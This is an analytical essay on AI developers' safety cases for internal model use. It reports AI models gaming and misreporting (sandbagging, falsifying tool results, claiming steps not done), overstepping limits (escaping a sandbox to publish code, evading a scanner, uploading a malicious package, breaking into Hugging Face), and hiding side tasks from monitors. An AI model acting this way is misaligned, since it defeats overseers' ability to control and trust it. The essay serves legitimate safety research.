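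| Strategic rule-breaking | Whether the model can gain by breaking rules while avoiding penalties from occasional checks | Limited, because a model could fail through poor planning |
| Oversight pattern | Whether the model can exploit regularities in how it is overseen | Weak |
| Decision sabotage | Whether the model can steer a person's decision without the person noticing | Weak as a test of stealth; models swayed people undetected 35–56% of the time |
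| Nine situational-awareness tests | Whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file | Variations on a single ability, not nine separate pieces of evidence |
| Two situational-awareness tests | Whether the model can repair a broken tool or find information in logs | One further ability each |

Eleven tests of situational awareness therefore amount to about three. They also mostly cover a single session, so they could miss awareness that builds up over weeks of work with stored memory. A model can also fail them for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as giving up easily or handling tools badly. The two most useful stealth tests are better, but a safety case about a model's ability to sabotage a company's research would rest largely on two tasks that don't involve research.

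#### The three counter-cases

Besides listing defeaters, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case has not justified its conclusion. They were not trying to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers first object that the model could have deliberately underperformed in the evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out. Testing for strategic awareness is also circular, because a model with enough of it to be dangerous would have both the means and a reason to fail the tests. The reviewers add that safety engineers normally want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can establish such a figure just by observing a system's behaviour in tests. This last objection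 applies to every AI model, so if it is decisive, no inability case built on behavioural tests could support a high-stakes decision.

The reviewers objected that the case's account of human oversight didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it, or how fast. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak, because AI agents work faster than people and in much larger numbers, and copies of one model share the same flaws. People who check thousands of good outputs also start to trust the next one. Google DeepMind had itself listed several of these doubts, including the possibility that companies would supervise AI less closely than staff because supervision is expensive.

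The last counter-case is that a developer can't justify a high-stakes deployment by testing the product alone. Makers of aircraft and medical devices also have to show that they control changes, employ competent people and can resist commercial pressure. An AI developer may keep updating its model after the tests, so the results would be for an earlier version. The model may even have helped to write the testing software. Without evidence about the organisation, a reviewer has no reason to think the tested model is the one in use.

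The review counts a case as incomplete if any defeater is unanswered, a demanding standard that probably no AI safety case published so far would meet. It is somewhat unfair to apply this standard to a document that may have been research, as Barrett and colleagues partly acknowledge when they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Their ratings are also judgements, and the two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been as harmless as Google DeepMind believed. The objections matter most for later models, because a poor argument about a weak model does little damage unless the developer reuses it for a strong one.

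### Why the argument fails past a research-automation threshold

A model that can do the work of an AI research team has to plan over long periods, find out what its computing environment allows, repair tools that break, and read logs to see why an experiment failed. Google DeepMind's situational-awareness tests check for several of these abilities. An agent that couldn't recognise that a configuration setting was blocking its work would be a poor research engineer, so its developer would keep training it until it could. A model that reaches a research-automation threshold should therefore pass most of the situational-awareness tests, unless it fails them on purpose.

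Barrett and colleagues make the same point about stealth and deception. Evading human monitoring takes creativity and planning, and deceiving someone requires an idea of what that person believes, which is useful in any chatbot. Developers improve these abilities between assessments because customers want them. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promoted the cybersecurity and "long horizon" capabilities of the model, which Google released on 28 October 2026. An inability case for internal use would need to show that the model is bad at both.

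Research ability and stealth are different, so a developer might hope to build a model that is excellent at research but bad at deception. The original case needs the model to lack only one of its two abilities, so it could drop the claim about situational awareness and rely entirely on the model's lack of stealth. But sabotaging research doesn't take the kind of stealth a spy needs. A subtle flaw in an experiment looks like an honest mistake, and a model that can design good experiments mostly knows how to design subtly bad ones. The amount of stealth required also falls as models improve, because staff hand over more work and check less of it. A model past the threshold would be getting closer to the dangerous level of stealth while that level was falling.

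A developer might reply that its tests still show no dangerous capability, whatever anyone expected. The reply overlooks how much a test result depends on what was likely beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For an early model with a 5% prior chance of having the capability, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.6%:

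(0.05 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) ≈ 0.016

For a model that can already automate research, the prior chance might be 90%. The same clean result then lowers it only to about 73%:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.73

The test is equally sensitive in both examples, but the second model is still probably dangerous. The 30% miss rate is also likely to grow, because more capable models are better at recognising tests. For the second model to be as unlikely to be dangerous as the first (1.6%), a test would have to miss the capability only about 1 time in 550. Nobody has shown that a test for stealth is nearly that sensitive.

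A developer arguing that its model is unable to cause severe harm would be telling reviewers that the model can't navigate the company's computer systems, while telling staff that it is good enough to replace a team of researchers. Both claims could be true, but a reviewer should ask for a very good explanation of why.

### Narrower claims that can survive

A developer could drop the claim that its model cannot cause severe harm and argue instead that it cannot cause particular harms. This is a better strategy, and some of these narrower claims can still hold after the model crosses a research-automation threshold, though usually not for long.

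In cybersecurity, for example, the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's tests, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Those challenges now barely distinguished a capable model from a dangerous one, so Google relied on 13 harder ones that simulate complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was above the alert threshold but below the Critical Capability Level. That narrower claim was reasonable in November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it could no longer make this kind of inability claim for that model.

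A developer might also claim that its model can't carry out complicated sabotage without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives this some support, since 99.98% of the transcripts it examined appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. The report also warns that legibility may be fragile. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, says that the reasoning of Google's next major model is readable by default, but that Argon can often defeat monitoring of it when motivated to do so, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. The worse performance is somewhat reassuring if the sabotage is itself hard, like a long attack on a secured network, but planting one flaw in an experiment isn't very hard. The claim also helps only if somebody monitors the reasoning, so the safety case has to include evidence about the monitor too.

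Google used to have a threshold for this ability. In November 2025, the second misalignment level in its framework described a model that could undermine human control undetected even when people monitored outputs such as its scratchpad. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, has no such level. It keeps the lower level, for a model able to evade basic oversight, in almost the same words, but only as a Tracked Capability Level, which requires no safety case. Anyone at Google making the narrower claim would now have to define the danger level from scratch.

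A developer could also argue that the model can't cause harm reliably. Outside testers said this about Gemini 3 Pro's attempts to sabotage research. How reassuring this is depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If staff notice and investigate, a model that succeeds one time in five will probably be caught before it does much damage. If a failed attempt looks like an ordinary bug, the model can keep trying, and with thousands of tasks a day it will soon succeed. So unreliability supports the developer's case only if the developer can show that its staff investigate bugs that look like sabotage.

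Finally, a developer can make a narrower claim about the setting, for instance that the model cannot push code into production because it has no permission to. This argument is sound and often the best one available, but it depends on the company's access controls rather than the model's abilities, so it fails if the permissions change. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the whole agent, with its tools, in conditions like those of real use, or limiting the claim to what the developer tested. A language model that fails a test by itself will often pass once it has a memory and a command line.

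Narrow claims like these are useful because each one removes a route to harm from the rest of the safety case. For example, the rest of the case might not need to address misuse by an employee who wants a biological weapon if tests show that the model can't supply the missing expertise. But narrow claims can't rule out sabotage of the research the model is used for, because a developer can't argue that a model is good at research but unable to do it badly on purpose. The developer has to argue instead that the model wouldn't try to sabotage the research, or that the developer's safeguards would catch it. A case built on narrow claims should therefore list the routes to harm that they leave open, so that readers don't mistake these claims for proof that the model is safe.

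### Where models stood in late 2026

Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), described the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the card, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro, some of them impressive, on its tests of AI research and misalignment. The model set off no alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had not, and Google judged it too inconsistent to reach the capability levels themselves. Inconsistency is better evidence that a model can't replace a research team than that it is harmless, because a company can't run its research on something that works only some of the time.

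Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn with a much longer safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Part of its assessment of chemical and biological risks addresses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, the doubt that opens Barrett and colleagues' first counter-case. The report also has a section on "AI control", which covers monitoring the model and preventing harmful actions. Google would need that section less if it were confident that its model was incapable of harm.

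thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. That isn't a finding that Argon can automate Google's research. It does matter, because of the practice that Google described in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as though the model might be there. If the level in question were one of the two for AI research, Google's framework would require a safety case before high-risk internal use.

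thezvi also found that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, with evidence pointing both ways on how much this affects the results. In one example he quotes, Argon reasoned that if it hijacked a compiler it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, and that it must not do so. Its behaviour in that case was good. But a model that can predict how researchers will write up its misconduct understands its situation fairly well, and a safety case could hardly argue that it lacks basic situational awareness.

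Anthropic has said that it has become harder to rule out that its models have reached its AI research threshold, as one would expect at a company whose models write most of its code. OpenAI's decision in September that Astra had reached the Critical level concerned cybersecurity, not self-improvement, so it doesn't settle whether Astra can automate research. But it weakens any argument that Astra could not cause severe harm inside the company, because a model that skilled at breaking into computer systems may not need much stealth to cause such harm.

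The burden of proof is on the developer, so its inability argument fails if it cannot rule out that its model has reached a capability threshold. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it does mean the developer can't rely on that argument to keep using the model.

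## Arguing that the model is aligned well enough to use

A developer that cannot show its model is incapable of severe harm can argue instead that the model would not try to cause it. The strongest version of this alignment argument is that the model has no harmful aims. A weaker version, which is usually enough, is that it has none it would act on in the setting the safety case covers, such as research work for the developer's staff. A model that would help a stranger commit fraud if asked in the right way may still do honest work for an engineer who makes no such request. But the claim holds only for that setting, which changes as developers give their internal models new tools and tasks.

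Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has much the same bad aims wherever it works, though it may hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves well almost all the time and badly only in particular circumstances, perhaps a rare combination of instructions and tools. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous, because the model can wait for its best opportunity or combine small acts over months. It is also easier to find, since almost every test could reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment can go undetected through many audits because the model really does behave well during them.

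### What behaviour, training and internals can show

A model's behaviour is the most direct evidence of its alignment. Developers put the model in simulated situations where it could gain from misconduct, let outside groups do the same, and read the records of its first weeks of real work. Even many clean results cannot rule out sabotage in situations nobody tested, though one clear act of sabotage proves that the model sometimes commits it. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported experiments in which leading models, working as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. The experiments show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so at work, because researchers designed the scenarios. A bad result can still be decisive. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which, Reuters reported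 in September 2026, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Evidence from the training process concerns what the model learned to do for reward. Anthropic sorts the possible causes of misalignment by whether they would leave traces in the training records. If training rewarded cheating, or if small cheats led to broader misconduct, the records should contain the cheats. The records would show no sign of the problem if the model picked up the bad behaviour from the text it was first trained on, if individually harmless examples added up to a bad lesson, or if the model already had bad aims and was hiding them. Anthropic believes that the blackmail it has seen from Claude models came from that initial text.

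For Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. It also had an early version of the model score each task from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage power-seeking. No task scored above 18, and staff reviewed every task that scored above 5. When Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on known ways of cheating, the monitor flagged about 90% of them at rates high enough to count as a severe problem. These checks make it less likely that Anthropic accidentally taught the model bad behavior, but they can't show what the model learned from good tasks. Some faulty tasks also got through, and the model trained on them before anyone noticed.

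Anthropic has also deliberately tried to create misaligned models, called model organisms after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce a model with subtle or consistent bad aims. In one study, researchers had to use heavy-handed training to instil a hidden objective, then further intensive training to stop the model from revealing it. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental misalignment, but the experiments used weaker models, and a more capable one may need less training to hide an objective.

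Researchers can also study the model's internal activity, an approach called interpretability. They search for patterns that correspond to, for example, deception, and can suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is the only evidence that a model could not fake simply by behaving well. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026. Anthropic thought they would probably, though not certainly, have found any misaligned goals that were active in a broad range of situations. It did not expect them to find goals that appear only in situations they hadn't studied, and it concedes that the field cannot yet give a full account of a model's goals. For now, interpretability mostly helps developers make sense of the other two kinds of evidence.

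All this evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Anthropic's company-wide risk report of February 2026 contains separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant of Sonnet 4.5. A safety case for internal use also needs a separate alignment assessment for each version.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has published more of this reasoning than any other developer, starting with a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that the company had in use in the summer of 2025. It concluded that the risk of their contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) had decided that Claude Opus 4 was below its research-automation threshold, so the company's policy did not yet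 depend on the report's conclusion. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine routes to catastrophe. Bowman found that current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them, and that the usual division of a safety case into capability, alignment and control is inadequate for these models. Requiring such a case before use begins is difficult in practice, since a developer may replace a model in less than six months. The pilot partly avoided this problem by extending its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. By April 2026 Anthropic had become more cautious, warning that alignment depends heavily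 on the details of a model's final training and saying that it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs that might change the result.

#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, shortly after the model's public launch. The company wrote it because it was losing confidence in the inability argument. In a survey, none of 16 staff thought that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic called its case for ruling this out more tenuous than for any earlier model, and the model had maxed out most of the automated tests. Instead of relying on that judgement, Anthropic made four claims:

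- Any model trained by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
- Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to take ambitious harmful actions easily while the company's safeguards are in place.

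Anthropic considers none of the first three sufficient on its own to rule out dangerous goals. The last two are claims about what the model is unable to do. The alignment argument needs them because finding no problem is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden one. The alignment argument therefore weakens as models improve, just as the inability argument does.

The claim about training rests largely on the fact that many people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, without seeing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledges that this reasoning cannot justify using all its future models. It works only when the step between models is small and people have used the earlier model widely enough for a problem to show.

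The assessment itself found a fair amount of misconduct. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without authorisation to complete a task, collected authentication tokens (digital keys to accounts) aggressively, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic concluded that a goal of finishing the assigned work explains this pattern better than a hidden aim does. That is plausible, but a model can do harm without a hidden aim. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to get a better score on a test. A safety case that looks only for hidden aims could approve a model that breaks rules to finish its tasks.

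Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad aims using SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main one. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. This inference is sound for harms that take many acts but much weaker for harms that take only one, because a model with an 18% chance each time would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting through five independent attempts undetected (0.18^5 ≈ 0.0002). Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not strong evidence, since it had no human score for comparison and did not specially train the model to do its best. Anthropic also tested whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never see it, but discarded the results because it had not drawn out the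 model's full ability.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. No one can have that evidence when a developer is deciding whether its staff may start using a model.

#### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more access and checked on it less often. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

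By this point Anthropic had largely given up arguing that the model was incapable of causing harm. It thought that Mythos Preview might manage every task on its list of routes to harm, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It still argued that the model couldn't do these things both secretly and reliably, and that it wouldn't try. Like other developers, Anthropic also relies on monitoring, which should reveal harmful acts, and on containment, which limits what the model can reach. For each route, it gives these safeguards one rating and alignment another, then combines the two.

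The table shows how much weight Anthropic gave, in each report, to the model's likely lack of any propensity to take each route.

| Route to harm | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, deliberate underperformance on safety research | Strong | Moderate |
| A few targeted acts against safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate |
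| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself off the company's systems | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic's confidence fell on three routes and rose on none, yet the headline rating still began with "very low". The headline ratings also don't show a slight change in scope. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April one excludes "honest mistakes".

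Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the April assessment, the most important of which concerns the first weeks of internal use. "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed", the company wrote of its decision to let staff use Mythos Preview. Early versions took reckless measures to get past obstacles and, in rare cases, seemed to conceal what they had done. The most worrying behaviour appeared during real use in complex settings, not in Anthropic's tests. The company then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour and saw no severe incidents of this kind in later versions. So the evidence that persuaded Anthropic the final model was acceptable came partly from using an earlier version that, in hindsight, it had not understood well enough.

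A technical error had also given the software that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had stated in its February report that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to appear in any particular way. Anthropic presumably believed this when it wrote the report, so a developer can build a case in good faith on a false statement about its own training, and a reviewer who never sees the training code could not find the mistake.

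Anthropic tests its audits on model organisms, and the audits detected the misaligned models in the first three exercises. In the fourth, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only under conditions that the audit did not create, and the audit missed it. Anthropic's usage monitoring did detect the behaviour. The company considers the failure consistent with its claim that audits can miss behaviour that never occurs during the audit or in pilot use. It adds that if Mythos Preview had the same fault, the fault would cause no harm until staff began using the model in a new way.

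From all this, Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. The conclusion depends on the claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research singles out that claim in a critique, but it does not consider current assessments crucial, because a model at this level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That may well be right about Mythos Preview, but it also means that the rating rests partly on the model's limited capabilities, and that the next model would need a better assessment to justify the same rating.

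#### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude Opus 5 came out in July under the old rating, and Opus 5.5 came out in September under the new one.

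During one of those incidents a later model, Claude Mythos 5, went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Anthropic considered this the most concerning misalignment in the incidents. It weakens the alignment argument more than a poor test score would, because the model did something harmful on the real internet that Anthropic had not intended. In April the company had predicted that a much more capable model with the same propensities as Mythos Preview would probably receive a higher risk rating. The incidents suggested that the propensities had not improved enough to offset the growth in capability.

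Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the change was, because neither word comes with a probability. "Low" could mean twice the old risk or a hundred times it. According to Axios, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which seems to be more powerful than Mythos, and was not broadly slowing its development. Without a release, the risk report is the main public account of whether Model 2 is safe for Anthropic to have.

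thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page August report, calls some of its new information alarming but ends up moderately reassured, provided that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and did not expect the company to disclose them all. Admitted mistakes are a reasonable sign of an honest report. They are also evidence about the quality of the work on which the alignment argument depends, and Anthropic itself wrote in April that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

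### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose that a developer gives its model 1,000 chances to misbehave and the model takes none of them. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such tasks, the chance of seeing 1,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^1,000. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of tasks. Anthropic says that about 30,000 of its agents run at once. If each is doing one task like those in the test, the bound allows:

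0.003 × 30,000 = 90

A perfect score on 1,000 tests is consistent with up to about 90 misbehaving agents at any moment. The true number may well be zero, but the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, and the test alone does not rule out 90.

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of clean tests. It would take about 90,000 to bring it below one agent in 30,000, and about 30 million to bring it down to an attempt on 1 task in 10 million, the rate that the worked risk budget allowed with two overlapping safeguards. A small test is also likely to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its workarounds, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million completions. A sample of 1,000 completions would have had at most a 0.2% chance of containing even one such case. Anthropic could measure something that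 rare only because staff were already using the model heavily.

Even the figure of 90 depends on several generous assumptions. The tests must be independent. If the 1,000 tests are really 100 small variations on each of 10 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 10 independent tests, which would raise the upper bound to about 26%. The graders must also notice every failure. If they miss one in ten, the figure rises from 90 agents to 100. The model, its instructions and its tools must be the same in the tests as in use.

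Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. The calculation treats them as a random sample of the agents' future work, which no developer has before that work begins. Testers instead write scenarios they think will tempt a misaligned model. These may be harder than ordinary work, which makes the bound too pessimistic, or may miss the situation in which the model would misbehave, which makes the bound worthless. Copies of a model also share its faults, so misconduct would probably not be spread evenly at 90 bad agents a day. There might be none for months, until a new tool led thousands of agents to misbehave at once.

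Developers don't rely on test counts alone. Evidence about a model's training and internals also matters. If there is already good independent reason to think the model harmless, 1,000 clean results add to it, but on their own they are a weak basis for trusting 30,000 agents with a company's research.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it is aligned. Anthropic called this problem, known as evaluation awareness, the biggest challenge in its assessment of Opus 4.6. The model reasoned openly about whether it was in a test about as often as Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic found that evaluation awareness had a moderate effect on the model's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful requests.

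Mythos Preview seems to be more aware of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected a test but did not write this down. If the model behaved well in those transcripts only because it suspected a test, only 710 of 1,000 clean results would be informative, and the upper bound would rise to about 0.42%, or roughly 126 of the 30,000 agents. Even that is optimistic, because tests that offer a chance of serious misconduct are probably the most likely to arouse suspicion. If the model recognised all of those, the clean results would provide almost no evidence about the harms the safety case is meant to address.

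Anthropic responded partly by suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test and rerunning the tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but its tendency to deceive, seek power or preserve itself changed little. This is useful evidence, and a jump in sabotage would have been alarming. Anthropic admits it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits, some of which ran on copies of its real code.

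Anthropic relies more on records of real internal use, which it calls inherently immune to evaluation awareness. A model doing real work has no test to recognise, but it can still wrongly believe it is in one, or act as though it were. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet, although Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Its stated belief may have been sincere or an excuse. Either way, a model that tends to treat the world as a test could behave as badly at work as it does in its worst test. Anthropic concedes that real use is also less varied and less adversarial than testing. Before internal use begins, there are no such records.

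A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is useful evidence of alignment only to the extent that it shows the model's actual thinking. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought is complete, but it makes the weaker claim that a model cannot do long, step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing about it. In one test that supports this claim, researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding useful information in the exact wording.

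The weaker claim is becoming harder to rely on. Earlier Claude models almost never completed a secret side task in SHADE-Arena unnoticed when they wrote long reasoning, but Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. When testers told it to attempt only tasks it was confident of hiding, it chose a single task and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts. It did worse under the same instruction in another test, so the 35% may be a coincidence. In a test of its research ability, it had several unfairly good answers and deliberately submitted a weaker one to look less suspicious. Anthropic knows this because the transcript was legible. The model also suspected it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, but a reviewer who had only its written reasoning would have concluded that it took those tests at face value.

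Even fully legible reasoning would miss some sabotage, since Anthropic says that a model could probably underperform on safety research without spelling anything out.

### Training a model to be honest through debate

Another approach tries to avoid having to catch a model that may be good at hiding. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI company that uses an agent internally for AI research and worries that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. Two copies of the model argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that honesty is the winning strategy even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

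The case for using the agent rests on four main claims. The first is that the agent has become good at the debate game, and the second is that being good at the game implies it is mostly honest. The third is that it stays honest during use because the company keeps training it. The fourth is that the setting can tolerate occasional errors, so the agent doesn't have to be perfectly honest. If all four held, a company could trust the agent without having to outwit it, and the argument would not automatically weaken as the agent became more capable.

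Nobody has established all four. A model could hold back during training and look like a good debater without having learned the honest strategy, so the company needs some guarantee that training explored what the model can really do. A dishonest debater might win by building an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Human judges also make predictable mistakes that a skilled debater could learn to exploit. Assuming that errors are tolerable is reasonable for research that depends on thousands of small results, because one false result does limited damage. The assumption fails for an act that causes severe harm the first time, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server. The sketch concludes that its own argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on alignment arguments.

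*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established safety practice. Engineers in other industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment cases tend to justify a finished system when the developer is ready to deploy it. This criticism fits Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, which came out after the model launched, better than it fits the debate sketch, whose argument begins with how the developer trains the model. In April Anthropic came closer to the engineers' practice when it traced some of Mythos Preview's misconduct to gaps in its training tasks and added new tasks, but it found the problem only because staff were already using the model.

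## Gathering the evidence before staff may use the model

A developer can get some of the evidence it needs to approve a model only by using that model. This is the bootstrapping problem. Some failures appear only during long, realistic work, which tests reproduce badly. Developers also rely on their strongest models to run tests and analyse the results, so a model may help produce the evidence about its own safety.

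Driving instructors face a similar problem. Learners have to practise in real traffic long before anyone has shown that they drive safely. This is tolerable because the instructor sees each mistake as it happens and has a second brake pedal. When an AI agent works overnight on a company's research code, nobody is there to see its mistakes and step in, and the mistakes may be hard to recognise.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

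In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when some staff used the model under monitoring, it did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

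One incident came during an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the staff Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it offline, then published its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

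In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised it and tried again. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it meant to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, but a long series of actions that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

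OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also let users see more of what the model had done.

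Then OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

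The order of events was sound because a limited group encountered the failures first, and OpenAI tested the repairs before restoring the group's access. But the replay is limited evidence. OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the replay tested them on known failures and gives little information about new ones. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model does not always misbehave again, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The kill command was low in severity partly because it timed out. OpenAI published neither failure rates nor the number of staff involved, so outsiders can't tell how much the model was used during those quiet weeks.

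OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on the day this account appeared. A developer can run a careful pilot and still cause its worst damage in earlier tests.

### What Anthropic's 24-hour review missed

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model improved so much during training that the company added a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to the first usable version. During the review, only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

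Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They gave the model a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding work, looked for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and suppressed its awareness of being tested. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys. Research leadership reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block on internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

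The review correctly found no coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused the thefts even under pressure. It was also right that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that the model tended to misrepresent its own work by reporting steps it had not done or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong.

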